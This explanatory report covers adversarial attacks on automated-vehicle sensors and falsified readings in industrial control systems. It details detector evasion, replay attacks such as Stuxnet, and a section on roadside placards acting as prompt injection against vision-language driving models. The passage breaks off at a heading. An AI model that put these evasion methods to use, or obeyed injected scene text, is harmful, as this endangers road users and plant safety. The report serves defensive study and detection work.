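# Detecting adversarial inputs in automated vehicles and industrial control systems

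## Adversarial inputs, and where vehicles and plants rely on learned models

An adversarial input is data that someone has altered or staged to make a learned model give a wrong output. A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules written by an engineer. Automated vehicles use such models to find road users, lane markings and signs in sensor data. Water works, refineries and power stations use them mainly to monitor the process and predict when equipment will need repair. In both settings, a wrong output can have physical consequences, such as a car braking for no reason or a valve staying open. Engineers therefore add detectors, which flag inputs or readings as falsified or abnormal, and fallbacks, which determine what the car or plant does next.

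When a car with intelligent speed assistance passes a 30 km/h sign, its camera photographs the sign, a neural network classifies it, and the car warns the driver or limits its own speed. All new cars sold in the EU from July 2024 must have this function, according to the European Commission's *Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) set to become mandatory across Europe*. The function combines the camera's result with satellite positioning, according to the British consumer organisation Which? (2024). If a few stickers on the sign make the network output 80 instead of 30, the camera supplies the wrong limit even though every part of the car is working as built.

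A sensor in a water tank measures the level and sends it to a programmable logic controller (PLC), the industrial computer that reads sensors and drives pumps, valves and motors. Suppose the PLC opens the inlet valve when the level falls to 0.5 metres and closes it at 0.8. An attacker who freezes the reported level at 0.6 metres while the tank is filling keeps the valve open until the tank overflows. Reporting too high a level keeps the valve closed, and the tank runs empty. Both outcomes are among the attacker's goals in *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025), which uses a water treatment testbed called SWaT.

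### What counts as an adversarial input

The standard definition starts from a genuine input x, say a photograph of the 30 km/h sign stored as a long list of pixel values, and a model f that labels it correctly. An altered version x′ is adversarial if

f(x′) ≠ f(x) and ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε.

The first condition means that the label changes, and the second limits the size of the alteration. The double bars denote the distance between the two images, and ε is the largest distance the attacker may use. The subscript p specifies how distance is measured. With p = 2 it is the straight-line distance over all pixel values, with p = ∞ the largest change to any single value, and with p = 0 the number of values that changed. An attacker who knows the model looks for the change δ, within that limit, that makes the loss L(x + δ, y) as large as possible. Training is meant to reduce the loss, which grows as the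 output moves away from the true label y.

Defining an adversarial input as a small change to an original input x works for an attacker who edits image files, but poorly for roads. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) gave the reasons early on. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover it with a picture of another sign, put a bag over it or knock it down. These are all large changes in pixels, and all are easier than computing a subtle pattern. Pixel distance also poorly reflects what people notice. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel is nearly invisible but counts as a large change by most distance measures. Conversely, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues, 2019) shows that a small red circle on a white sign is obvious to a viewer but can score lower than a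 faint grey one, because the red alters fewer colour channels. The paper also reports that a pattern needs to be fairly strong to survive resizing and printing. Finally, the definition leaves out attacks that have no original input, such as a poster of a sign where none stood before.

Subtlety still has some value, because an alteration that nobody notices stays in place longer. Morgulis and colleagues restricted theirs to shades of grey so that it might pass for wear or sun damage. But Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attacker would need an indistinguishable change, and found no compelling case. They dropped ε from the definition and kept only the attacker's intention to cause a mistake. That definition suits cars and plants better. At the water tank, there is no image for a person to inspect, and a false reading can differ from the true one by any amount that still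 looks plausible to operators and any detector.

Adversarial inputs also differ from faults because they are intentional. A stop sign blown over by the wind and one knocked over by a vandal look the same to the camera, and the car must cope with both. A level sensor that accidentally sticks at 0.6 metres floods the tank just as the attacker does. Unfamiliar inputs can also cause errors without any tampering. A model trained on one production process becomes less accurate once the plant changes that process. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, likewise treat rain, fog and glare as conditions that can strengthen or mask an attack, not as attacks.

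A detector's designer should care whether a fault or an attacker caused an error, because only an attacker looks for weak spots. Gilmer and colleagues point out that inputs produced by a method that ignores the defender's model follow a fixed statistical pattern, so the defender can collect samples and learn to recognise it. If the method takes the model into account, the pattern shifts whenever the defence does, and the defender has nothing stable to learn.

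The boundary between adversarial inputs and ordinary hacking is less clear. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST (2025)), leaves attacks on the computers that run a model to traditional cybersecurity. The distinction is clear on a road, where an attacker can place a sticker without breaking into a computer. In a plant, the attacker usually has to break into a network to change the level reading. The false reading becomes an adversarial input once a learned model processes it and makes an error.

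### The vehicle pipeline

Most automated vehicles pass sensor data through a chain of modules. Cameras deliver images, lidar times laser pulses to build a three-dimensional cloud of points, and radar uses radio waves to measure distance and speed. Makers differ widely in the sensors they fit. Gupta and Passerone list 8 to 11 exterior cameras and no lidar for Tesla, and 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars for Waymo's sixth-generation system. Software then synchronises the data and, in many vehicles, performs sensor fusion, which combines data from the different sensors into one picture of the surroundings.

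The perception network turns the data into a list of objects. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a survey of 48 studies, represents each entry for a camera image as a box around the object, a label and a confidence score. Tracking connects the entries from one moment to the next, so that repeated detections of a pedestrian are treated as one moving object. Other modules estimate where the car is on its map and predict where the objects around it will go. Planning chooses a path and a speed, and control converts these into steering, throttle and brake commands.

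Learned models are most common in the middle of the chain. Gupta and Passerone place them, alongside hand-written rules, in object detection, classification, localisation, tracking and the prediction of behaviour. Some newer designs do not separate these tasks into modules. *AD²* (2026) examines "end-to-end" systems that train perception and planning together and leave only the last step to a controller. Ordinary vehicles also rely on machine perception. Since 7 July 2026, the EU has required every new car and van to have emergency braking that detects pedestrians and cyclists, according to the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026).

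Khan and colleagues stress that each module treats the output of the one before it as correct. A perception error can therefore reach the brakes, though it can also disappear before it gets there. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of sensor attacks on cars, ground robots and drones, argue that a false measurement matters only if its effect persists through fusion and all later stages.

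An alteration that hides a speed-limit sign from the recognition network 90% of the time may hide it from the car much less often, because of the steps that follow recognition. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, found that commercial systems commonly store a sign once they have recognised it and keep it until the car has passed. An attacker who wants to hide a sign must therefore fool the network at every moment when it could have recognised the sign, while one success is enough to make a false sign appear. If the car gets 20 independent chances to see the sign, and the alteration hides it at 90% of moments, the sign stays hidden with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Real video frames are not independent, so this figure is only an illustration.

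### The plant hierarchy

Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers and networks that monitor and control physical processes. Its basic unit is the control loop. In the loop that NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) describes, a sensor measures some property of the process and sends the value to a controller. The controller compares the value with a target, called the set point, and sends commands to actuators such as valves, switches and motors. The actuators change the process and the loop repeats. Each cycle takes from milliseconds to minutes.

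The control loops sit below a hierarchy that engineers usually draw as the Purdue model. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in several countries, shows where learned models fit in this hierarchy.

| Level | What is there | At the water tank | Learned models |
|---|---|---|---|
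| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Level sensor, inlet valve | Supply data for models elsewhere |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs and similar units | PLC that opens and closes the valve | Small pre-trained models in some modern controllers, for instance to spot anomalies |
| 2: local supervision | Supervisory systems and operators' screens | Screen that shows the level | Models that look for early signs of equipment trouble |
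| 3: site-wide supervision | Data historian, the store of past readings | Months of level readings | Maintenance forecasts, advice to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office systems | Production and cost reports | Language models, analysis of plant and office data together |

Most learned models in plants run outside the control loop. The PLC at a tank follows fixed rules, so an attacker who only wants it to overfill the tank has no learned model to fool. The learned model that matters is more often the plant detector, which monitors sensor and actuator values and should flag a tank level that has stopped rising while water still flows in. Adversarial inputs in a plant therefore often target this detector, whereas those in a car typically target the perception network that guides the car's actions.

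The effect of a false reading also depends on where the attacker inserts it. A false value inserted between the sensor and the PLC misleads the controller and then passes up to the operator's screen and the historian, so all three hold the same false value. A value falsified above the PLC leaves the controller working normally and misleads only the people and models that monitor it.

### Detectors, thresholds and error rates

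A detector computes a score s(x) for each input and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold τ. For the tank, a simple score is the residual, the difference between the reported level and the level that a model predicts from the previous level and the flows in and out. If the model predicts 0.72 metres and the sensor reports 0.60, the residual is 12 centimetres, so a detector with a threshold of 2 centimetres raises an alarm.

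The true positive rate is the share of falsified inputs that trigger an alarm, and the false positive rate is the share of genuine inputs that do. Both rates depend on the alarm threshold. Lowering it from 2 centimetres to 1 catches smaller falsifications, but splashes and sensor noise set off more false alarms. Raising it reduces false alarms but lets larger falsifications go undetected.

Even a low false positive rate produces many false alarms when inputs arrive all day. A sensor that reports once a second produces 86,400 readings a day, so a false positive rate of 0.1% would produce about 86 false alarms. For a camera recording 30 frames a second, the same rate would produce 108 an hour. CISA warns that alarm errors distract operators and can cause needless downtime or further human error. According to NIST's taxonomy, anomaly detection needs very low rates of both false alarms and misses,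 and trying to achieve both makes the models easier to attack.

Computer-vision papers call a network that finds cars or signs an "object detector", but it is a perception network and does not flag adversarial inputs. Many detectors of adversarial inputs are themselves learned models, so an attacker can craft an input to fool them too.

### What an attacker knows and can touch

NIST's taxonomy sorts attackers by how much they know about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about it, including its training data and structure. This category includes adaptive attackers, who know the detector and shape the input to pass it. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model but may be able to submit inputs and watch the results. Gray-box attacks lie in between, such as when the attacker knows a network's design but not its trained parameters.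 Few outsiders have white-box knowledge of a commercial car, but analysts assume it anyway to see how a system holds up in the worst case.

An attacker may succeed without knowing the target model, because an input that fools one model sometimes fools another. Morgulis and colleagues, who could see only what a production car displayed, designed signs to fool a network of their own. In drive-by tests, the signs consistently fooled the car too. Later evidence suggests that this result does not generalise far. Wang and colleagues tested published sign-hiding attacks on four commercial car models, in 30 combinations of sign, method, source network and vehicle. Two combinations worked, one of them every time, and the other 28 had no effect. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6%. An attacker without inside knowledge may find a badly vulnerable car, but cannot count on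 any particular car being vulnerable.

Attackers differ in their access as well as their knowledge. Gupta and Passerone distinguish physical access to the surroundings or the sensors, remote access to signals and messages, and privileged access to stored data, models or software. The equipment needed depends on the sensor. A printed patch is enough to attack a camera, while attacking lidar requires a calibrated laser and attacking radar requires a programmable radio. Privileged access also allows poisoning, a slower attack in which the attacker corrupts the data used to train a model or detector.

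Studies of plants tend to assume an attacker with extensive knowledge and access. The SWaT model assumes someone who knows the dynamics of the process and its control inputs and outputs, and who can attack both over the network and on site. This assumption is strong but plausible. CISA notes that gathering operational data in one place, as training a model often requires, could help an intruder plan a more targeted attack.

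### Why these sectors are exposed

Anyone at the roadside can target a car's camera with a sticker, a mirror or a laser, because the camera takes in whatever light reaches it. Industrial plants have fences, but parts of them are at remote sites far from staff, and standard network equipment has replaced much of the isolated, proprietary technology that once kept outsiders away.

NIST's OT guide puts the lifetime of OT components at 10 to 15 years and sometimes longer, compared with three to five for office computers. Operators have to test software updates thoroughly and plan outages days or weeks ahead, and some controllers lack the memory and computing power for added security functions. A detector installed today may therefore face attacks that were unknown when its designers chose the threshold.

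People also have little time to respond to an alarm. At 50 km/h a car travels about 14 metres per second, so a person who needs two seconds to understand an alarm has travelled 28 metres before acting. Some industrial control loops run faster than people can reliably follow, which is why engineers automated them. Collisions and chemical releases also can't be reversed afterwards, as a fraudulent bank payment often can.

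Stopping a vehicle or plant at the first sign of trouble can create problems of its own. Unlike office computers, many industrial processes run continuously, and operators cannot halt them without affecting production. A car that brakes hard for a false alarm may be hit from behind. NIST's OT guide treats any security measure that impairs safety as unacceptable, and that rule applies to detectors as well.

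## How a vehicle's sensors can be fooled

A sticker on a road sign misleads the perception network but leaves the camera's picture accurate. A laser aimed at a lidar unit corrupts the measurement before any network processes it. Researchers have tried both kinds of attack on every major type of vehicle sensor, but mostly indoors or on a computer.

In their April 2026 survey, Khan and colleagues narrowed 124 candidate papers to 48 peer-reviewed studies published since 2019. Of these, 17 concern cameras, 17 lidar, seven radar and seven sensor fusion. They distinguish 20 attack methods by the medium the attacker uses, the part of the perception system that fails and the physical principle involved. In 41 of the 48 studies, the attacker manipulates what the sensor takes in.

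Only 15 of the papers include real-world tests, and fewer vary the weather or the light. The others rely on recorded drives or on simulators such as CARLA, which renders a virtual road and the sensor data a car would collect there. These tools do not fully reproduce how a printed patch looks on a real sign or how the atmosphere weakens a laser beam. Most academic laboratories cannot afford the closed tracks, safety drivers and instrumented cars needed for real-world tests.

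### Altered signs, vehicles and road surfaces

In the best-known experiments, from 2018, Eykholt and colleagues printed patterns that made perception networks miss stop signs. Their method, RP2, used stickers or a poster covering the whole sign. The original tests included no commercial vehicle, although headlines had been warning since 2017 that stickers could trick self-driving cars. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt the method, it hid the sign from the network it was designed to fool 60.5% of the time, close to the 63.5% in the original paper.

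Unlike a sign, which faces oncoming traffic, a vehicle is seen from all sides, so a pattern meant to hide it must work from many angles. Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, covered a full-size Audi with such a pattern. They targeted perception networks that merge several camera views into a top-down grid, which later stages use to locate other vehicles. They rendered the same scene with and without the Audi, then adjusted the pattern until the two grids differed as little as possible around the car's position.

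Networks that the team had not used when designing the pattern missed the camouflaged car in 51.18% of the cases where they had detected it in normal paint. A planner that receives no entry for the car ahead lacks the input it needs to brake for it. The figure comes from images taken with a purpose-built camera platform, so it does not show what a moving vehicle would have done.

Road surfaces can carry false objects too. Pavement artists draw distorted pictures that look solid from one position, and Shuvo and Hossain (2025), in *PHANTOM*, did the same with pictures of cars. The marking looks like a car only from the height and distance of an approaching car's camera. In the CARLA driving simulator, three of the four perception networks tested detected a vehicle in every frame from 7 metres away. At 30 to 40 mph this leaves 0.4 to 0.6 seconds to react, so the car would have to brake hard.

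The marking worked less well in rain. A second simulation covered cars that broadcast warnings to one another. The false emergency messages crowded the network, and the worst-case age of safety information rose by between 68% and 89%. All of these results come from simulation. The first set concerns only cameras, and a lidar would still have measured a flat road.

Light can mislead a car's cameras, as paint can. *TwinIR* (2026) describes an attack on a car that builds its own map of the road edges from six cameras. Near-infrared lamps, whose light people cannot see, are placed beside a fork or a bend. They make the bend appear to begin too early on the map, and the car's planned path can then cross the real edge of the road. Khan and colleagues point out that automotive cameras usually filter out wavelengths above roughly 700 nanometres, so an invisible source needs much more power than a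 visible one to register.

### Tests on commercial cars

Wang and colleagues tested four production cars with RP2 and two later sign-hiding methods, SIB and FTE. They chose these methods because all three had already fooled unfamiliar networks outside the laboratory. The cars came from a list of five: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, the researchers do not reveal which four they tested, and call them C1 to C4.

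C1 recognised only stop signs, C3 and C4 only speed-limit signs, and C2 both, which makes five pairs of car and sign. The team designed each method's patterns on two networks, giving six patterns for each pair and 30 combinations. They tested each combination three times by driving the car past the sign at 5 mph on an empty rooftop car park on sunny afternoons.

All four cars recognised the unaltered signs every time. Only two combinations worked, and both hid a stop sign from C2 in all three runs. One used RP2, which had fooled unfamiliar networks only 18.9% of the time in its original paper. C2's stop-sign recognition was therefore easier to fool than the research models, but none of the six patterns fooled its speed-limit recognition. FTE had fooled a commercial car in its own paper but fooled none of the four here.

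The overall success rate of 6.7% is a poor guide to any one car, since each combination produced either three successes or none. The team estimates that its findings apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. This seems high, because the figure covers all sales by the five brands on the list, and the team tested one model from each of four brands.

To find out why most attacks failed, the team showed each parked car a sign for one or three seconds, removed it, waited for up to a minute and drove past the spot. C2, C3 and C4 still responded as if the sign were there, every time. C1 no longer did after 20 seconds, the shortest wait. Remembering a sign makes it harder to hide, but this cannot fully explain why the attacks failed, because C1 withstood all six patterns without such a memory and C2 was vulnerable despite having one.

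#### A measure for the whole system

Attack papers usually report the share of video frames in which an attack works, averaged over distance. Suppose a pattern meant to hide a sign never works on the far half of the car's approach and always works on the near half. Its average is 50%, but a car with memory stores the sign on the far half, so the pattern never hides it from the driver. A false sign that the car detects only on the near half would have the same average, yet it would appear to the driver every time.

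Wang and colleagues replace the average with a product. Let d be the distance over which the car can recognise the sign. Divide it into n equal segments, and let fᵢ be the share of frames in segment i in which the attack works. A car that travels at speed v and needs time t to store a sign has d/(vt) chances to store it, or k = d/(nvt) chances per segment. The success rates for hiding a sign (SysHA) and for making a false one appear (SysAA) are then

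SysHA = f₁ᵏ × f₂ᵏ × … × fₙᵏ

SysAA = 1 − (1 − f₁)ᵏ × (1 − f₂)ᵏ × … × (1 − fₙ)ᵏ.

Suppose a car has five chances in all to detect a sign, and an attack works in half the frames of every segment. An attack that hides a real sign must work all five times, so it succeeds about 3% of the time. An attack that makes the car detect a false sign has to work only once, so it succeeds about 97% of the time.

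A hiding attack fails if it works poorly over any one stretch of the car's approach. In the team's outdoor measurements, RP2 hid a stop sign in nearly every frame beyond 20 metres, but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. For a car that travels at 30 mph and takes half a second to store a sign, the formula gives a success rate of about 2%. The published figures are averages over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and storage times of up to one second.

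| Method | Frames with sign hidden, known network | SysHA, known network | Frames with sign hidden, unfamiliar networks | SysHA, unfamiliar networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

RP2 scores higher against unfamiliar networks probably because its results there have no stretch as weak as that 10%.

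False signs score far higher on this measure. SIB's false stop sign reaches 87.6% against a known network and 64.2% against unfamiliar ones. The tests on the four cars covered only hiding attacks, so the prediction about false signs, which is the more worrying half, still needs to be tested on real vehicles.

Multiplying the segments' probabilities also assumes that success in one segment doesn't affect success in the next. If a pattern that works at 20 metres tends to keep working at 15, the formula underestimates how easy it is to hide the sign. The formulas also don't cover a sign altered to show a different speed limit. That attack must work at the farthest point of the approach if the car keeps its first reading, or at the nearest point if later readings replace earlier ones.

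### Repeating patterns and stereo cameras

A stereo camera estimates distance from two images taken side by side. Software finds the same point in both images and measures how far it has shifted between them. The distance is

Z = fB/s,

where f is the focal length in pixels, B the gap between the lenses and s the shift in pixels. Close objects shift more than distant ones.

An accurate distance estimate depends on matching the right points in the two images. Stripes and checks contain many points that look alike, so the software may match a stripe in the left image to the neighbouring stripe in the right. For a stereo camera with a focal length of 700 pixels and lenses 12 centimetres apart, a car 20 metres away shifts by 4.2 pixels between the two images. If the software picks a stripe three pixels further along, it measures a shift of 7.2 pixels and puts the car at 11.7 metres.

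In *Illusion of Depth* (September 2026), Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues used simple repeating patterns to control this error. On the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera, they could make an obstacle appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer than it was. They trace the weakness to how stereo cameras sample pixels and are calibrated. They found it in every type of system they tested, including two standard matching algorithms, three learned models, a second commercial camera and a model that combines stereo images with lidar. An attacker can design the patterns without machine learning.

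*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, 2026) describes a driving test in which researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The perception system of the car behind judged part of that vehicle to be closer than it was. Half a second of this was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used driving framework. The team also showed that the attack is feasible at up to 40 km/h, but in the CARLA driving simulator rather than on a road.

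If the car instead places an obstacle 20 metres too far away, it has less time to stop, which could be worse than braking needlessly. Neither error is proof of an attack. Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, notes that the problem can occur naturally, and the stripes of a fence are enough to cause it.

*DoubleStar* (2021) had already attacked stereo matching with two bright light sources, which appear as glowing spots in the two images. The software matched one spot to the other as if they were a single object and reported a nearby obstacle. That attack needs strong lights shining at the camera, whereas a repeating pattern only has to be on the obstacle.

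### Pulsed light and high-dynamic-range cameras

A single exposure cannot capture both a dark tunnel wall and the daylight beyond the exit. Many cameras therefore take several exposures in quick succession, short ones for the bright areas and long ones for the dark, and merge them into one high-dynamic-range (HDR) image. Merging works only if the lighting stays about the same between exposures.

A pulsing lamp can disrupt a camera that merges several exposures into one image, because it adds more light to some exposures than to others. In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) aimed such a lamp at eight camera systems. Depending on the camera, the merged image came out too dark, too bright or partly washed out. The distortion occurs inside the camera, before the image reaches a perception network, so the attacker does not need to know which network the car uses.

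Under timed pulses of light, half of the frames from an iPhone 16 Pro were at least 80% darker than under a steady lamp of matching brightness. A Wyze security camera responded as if visibility were poor in all ten trials, but never did so under steady or irregularly flashing light. The timing of the pulses clearly matters, though it may not account for the whole effect. A camera without HDR also lost at least half its brightness in 27% to 30% of frames.

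In a more modest test on a car, the team parked it 3 metres from the lamp and fitted it with a comma 3X, a camera unit that runs the driver-assistance software OpenPilot. The display showed a green path when the road was clear and a red one when an object blocked it, but under the pulsing lamp it showed neither. The area around a traffic cone lost at least half its brightness in 23% of frames, and the contrast between cone and background fell by up to 90.8%. A pedestrian and a speed-limit sign became brighter instead, and glare obscured parts of the scene.

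A path missing from the display does not show that the car would make a dangerous manoeuvre. The researchers could not observe OpenPilot's internal processing, and they do not claim that its perception, planning or control failed. In their simulations, the effect dropped sharply beyond about 10 metres, and in daylight it stayed below about 8% even at the closest settings. The study therefore gives little reason to expect trouble for a car driving by day, though a car waiting at a dark junction is a more plausible target.

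### Heat and thermal cameras

Thermal cameras form an image from the infrared radiation that objects emit, which helps a car find pedestrians in darkness or fog. Some developers of automated vehicles, including Zoox and Nuro, have added them to their vehicles. *The Heat is On* (Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes three weaknesses in how these cameras produce an image. An attacker can exploit all three with an ordinary heat lamp, whose radiation is invisible to drivers and pedestrians.

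A thermal camera's contrast adjustment is one weakness. The raw image distinguishes thousands of heat levels, which the camera compresses into 256 shades. It normally distributes the shades unevenly so that people and objects stand out, but in a scene with very varied temperatures, the common methods spread them evenly. A hot lamp then takes up so much of the range that a pedestrian fades into the background. Average precision, a standard accuracy score for perception networks, fell by up to 50% for pedestrians and by 45% for networks that combine thermal and ordinary images.

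An attacker can also exploit the camera's calibration, which adjusts its pixels every two to five minutes to correct for drift. If a heat source shaped like a person is in view during calibration, perhaps while the car waits at a traffic light, it leaves an imprint in later images. The perception network can then detect a pedestrian minutes after the source has gone. Finally, the lens and shutter can create a ghost image of a heat source elsewhere in the frame, which the network may also mistake for an obstacle.

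In driving tests at up to 40 km/h, the networks missed real pedestrians in up to 100% of cases, and attempts to create false obstacles succeeded up to 91% of the time. These figures describe the networks' output, and such errors could lead to emergency braking, a car that stops and doesn't move again, or a collision. The attacker is assumed to know the camera's contrast settings and calibration interval, but manuals and data sheets often contain this information.

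### False echoes for lidar and radar

A lidar calculates distance by multiplying half the travel time of its laser pulse by the speed of light, so an echo after 67 nanoseconds means an object is 10 metres away. In lidar spoofing, the attacker fires laser pulses that the receiver registers as echoes, which adds points to the lidar's point cloud where there is no object. If the points resemble a car or a pedestrian, the perception network detects an obstacle, and the vehicle may brake for it. An attacker can also blind the receiver with very strong light, so that real objects disappear from the point cloud.

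Spoofing lidar with false pulses is difficult because each pulse must arrive within a narrow time window to appear at the right distance, and must also pass the receiver's signal processing. Eight of the studies surveyed by Khan and colleagues use this kind of spoofing, making it the most common attack on lidar in their survey. They also found that attacks on lidar and radar mostly assume white-box knowledge, while successful black-box attacks are largely confined to cameras.

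Simple objects can also mislead a lidar. Cargo on a vehicle's roof changes the reflections and can make the network miss the vehicle underneath. A mirror deflects the pulse, so the lidar either receives no echo or puts the reflected object in the wrong place. Such mirrors need neither power nor precise timing, and *MirrorGuard* (2026) treats them as a separate attack.

Automotive radar transmits a radio signal whose frequency changes in a regular pattern and compares it with the echo. An attacker who imitates the signal can create a phantom vehicle, suppress the echo of a real one, or falsify a real one's speed. A false speed may cause the car behind to respond to braking that isn't happening or miss real braking. Radar has attracted much less research than cameras or lidar, even though cars depend on it most in bad weather.

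### Text that a driving model may read as an instruction

Some newer driving systems use a vision-language model, which takes in images and written instructions and can produce a description of the scene or a driving decision. The model can also read a roadside placard, and it processes those words alongside its instructions. Nothing in its design guarantees that it will treat the words only as part of the scene, as its developers intend. A placard telling cars to proceed could therefore influence the driving decision while a pedestrian is crossing.

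In that case the camera works properly and the model reads the words correctly, but it wrongly treats them as instructions it should follow. The attacker needs no computed pattern or special equipment, so the low success rates of stickers on commercial cars don't show that this attack would usually fail. Developers can't simply make the model ignore text, because real road signs also give written instructions. The model has to judge who put up a sign and whether it applies, which is harder than recognising it.

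### Use on public roads

The real-world results above come from researchers who tested under controlled conditions. Wang and colleagues had a rooftop to themselves, Domeke and colleagues used a parked car, and the Florida team drove at a closed test facility. Their experiments show that some attacks work on real sensors and, occasionally, on production cars. They do not show whether anyone has carried out a malicious attack on a public road. Wang and colleagues also reported their results to the manufacturers of all four cars.

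Crash counts do not settle the question either. Khan and colleagues cite 617 crashes of automated vehicles reported to the US road-safety regulator between July 2021 and May 2024, but the figure is not broken down by cause. An investigator could find a sticker on a sign days later, but a pattern projected for half a second leaves nothing at the scene, and someone may have removed a heat lamp minutes before the car braked.

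## How readings in an industrial plant can be falsified

Attackers have falsified readings at working industrial sites, while the experiments on vehicles don't show whether anyone has attacked a car's sensors in real traffic. Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, sent recorded values to the control room of an Iranian uranium enrichment plant while it damaged the machines. In 2026, intruders altered the data on operators' screens at several US infrastructure organisations.

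A sensor converts the level in a water tank to a number, which passes through several computers before an operator reads it or an engineer looks it up months later. Anyone who can write to one of those computers can change the number, so none of these attackers had to fool a sensor.

### Where a reading can change

The PLC should close the inlet valve of the tank described earlier when the level reaches 0.8 metres. Suppose the true level has reached 0.9 metres and an attacker wants the reading to be 0.6 metres.

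| Where the value changes | Who or what it misleads | Where the true level still appears |
|---|---|---|
| At the sensor or on its cable | Controller, operator, plant detector, historian | Only at the tank itself |
| In the PLC | Operator and historian, and the controller too if the change comes before its program runs | On the sensor's cable |
| Between the PLC and the supervisory system | Operator, historian, any detector that uses their data | In the PLC |
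| On the operator's screen | Operator | In the PLC and usually the historian |
| In the historian | Investigators, models trained later | Wherever the live value went |

In each short cycle, a PLC copies the sensor values into its memory, runs its program on them, and sends commands to the valves and pumps. If an attacker overwrites the copied value with 0.6 before the program runs, the PLC keeps the valve open because it is calculating with the false value. An attacker who can replace the program can make the PLC hold the valve open whatever the sensors measure, and report 0.6 to the control room.

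The same program often contains the alarm and the emergency shutdown, such as a rule that closes the valve and alerts the operator when the reading exceeds 0.85 metres. If an attacker deletes that rule, every reading stays true, but the operator notices a reading above the limit only by looking at the right screen at the right time.

Operators use these screens to read the supervisory systems connected to the PLCs, according to a fact sheet from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and CISA (2024). An attacker who changes only the screen leaves the true value unchanged everywhere else, so an operator who checks the historian or walks to the tank will notice the difference.

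A plant detector receives the true level only if it collects its data before the point where the attacker alters the reading. If the attacker changes the value in the PLC, a detector that reads from the supervisory system receives the same false 0.6 as the operator. A separate connection to the sensor avoids this but requires extra equipment.

Changing old values in the historian does not affect the tank today, but engineers train plant detectors and maintenance models on those records. A model trained on months of false levels may treat a dangerous pattern as normal. This is a form of poisoning, and it can happen even when the attacker does not intend to corrupt a model, because false values from an unnoticed attack also end up in the historian.

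### Access and physical law

Unlike someone who alters a road sign, a plant attacker usually has to break into a network first. Once inside, the attacker can set a reading to an exact value, for example by writing 0.60 into a PLC's memory. That part is easier than designing a printed pattern for a sign, which has to work from many distances and angles and in changing light.

The harder part is making the false number agree with everything else the plant measures. The level in a tank depends on the flows in and out:

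dh/dt = (q_in − q_out) / A,

where h is the level, q_in and q_out are the flows, and A is the area of the tank's base. Suppose the base measures 2 square metres, and 3 cubic metres of water flow in per hour while 1.8 flow out. The level then rises by 0.6 metres an hour, or 1 centimetre a minute. If the attacker freezes the reading at 0.6 metres, the flow meters imply a level of 0.9 after half an hour. Comparing such values is the basis of many plant detectors.

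To remove the contradiction, the attacker can also falsify the inflow reading to show 1.8 cubic metres an hour. But the pump that supplies the tank is still delivering 3, and the tank it draws from is emptying at that rate. The attacker has to falsify the readings for both, and continue until the next affected quantity is one that nobody measures. The number of readings falsified depends on how many sensors the plant has and how many the attacker can reach.

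Attacking the plant is also harder because the deception must last longer. The projected pattern in the Florida driving test had to last only half a second, whereas the false readings at the tank must remain convincing for the half hour it takes the water to rise from 0.6 to 0.9 metres. An operator may intervene at any point during that time.

### Replaying recorded values

In a replay attack, the attacker records genuine readings and reports them again later in place of the current ones. If the recording starts at time t₀ and lasts for T seconds, the value reported at a later time t is

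y′(t) = y(t₀ + ((t − t₀) mod T)),

where y is the genuine reading and "mod T" means that the recording starts again each time it ends. The attacker doesn't need to understand the process. The levels, flows and valve positions already agree with one another, and even the sensor noise is real, provided the attacker recorded all of them over the same period.

Stuxnet, which researchers widely attribute to the United States and Israel, is the best-known example. It targeted the enrichment plant at Natanz, where centrifuges spin uranium gas at high speed. The plant's control network was not connected to the internet, so the software probably travelled on USB sticks or contractors' laptops. The industrial security analyst Ralph Langner published a detailed study of the code in 2013. One part of the code ran on the Siemens PLCs that protected groups of centrifuges from excess pressure.

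According to Langner, the Stuxnet code on the programmable logic controller (PLC) first recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor values. It then closed valves so that gas built up in the centrifuges, and replayed the recording in a loop until the attack ended. The PLC's original program kept running, but it received the recorded values, as did the operators in the control room and any alarm software that relied on the same data.

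A recording this short works only for a process that hardly changes. In the tank, where the level rises by 1 centimetre a minute, a 21-second loop would show the level rising by 3.5 millimetres, dropping back and rising again. The attacker would need to record a whole cycle of filling and emptying, and start the replay at the same point in the cycle as the recording.

Replayed readings also don't reflect anything that happens during the replay. If an operator opens the outlet valve and the displayed level doesn't fall, the display must be wrong. A change in the weather or the town's water demand can also expose the recording. Replay is one kind of concealment attack, in which an attacker alters reported readings to hide a real disturbance from the plant's detector.

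### The 2026 campaign against US controllers

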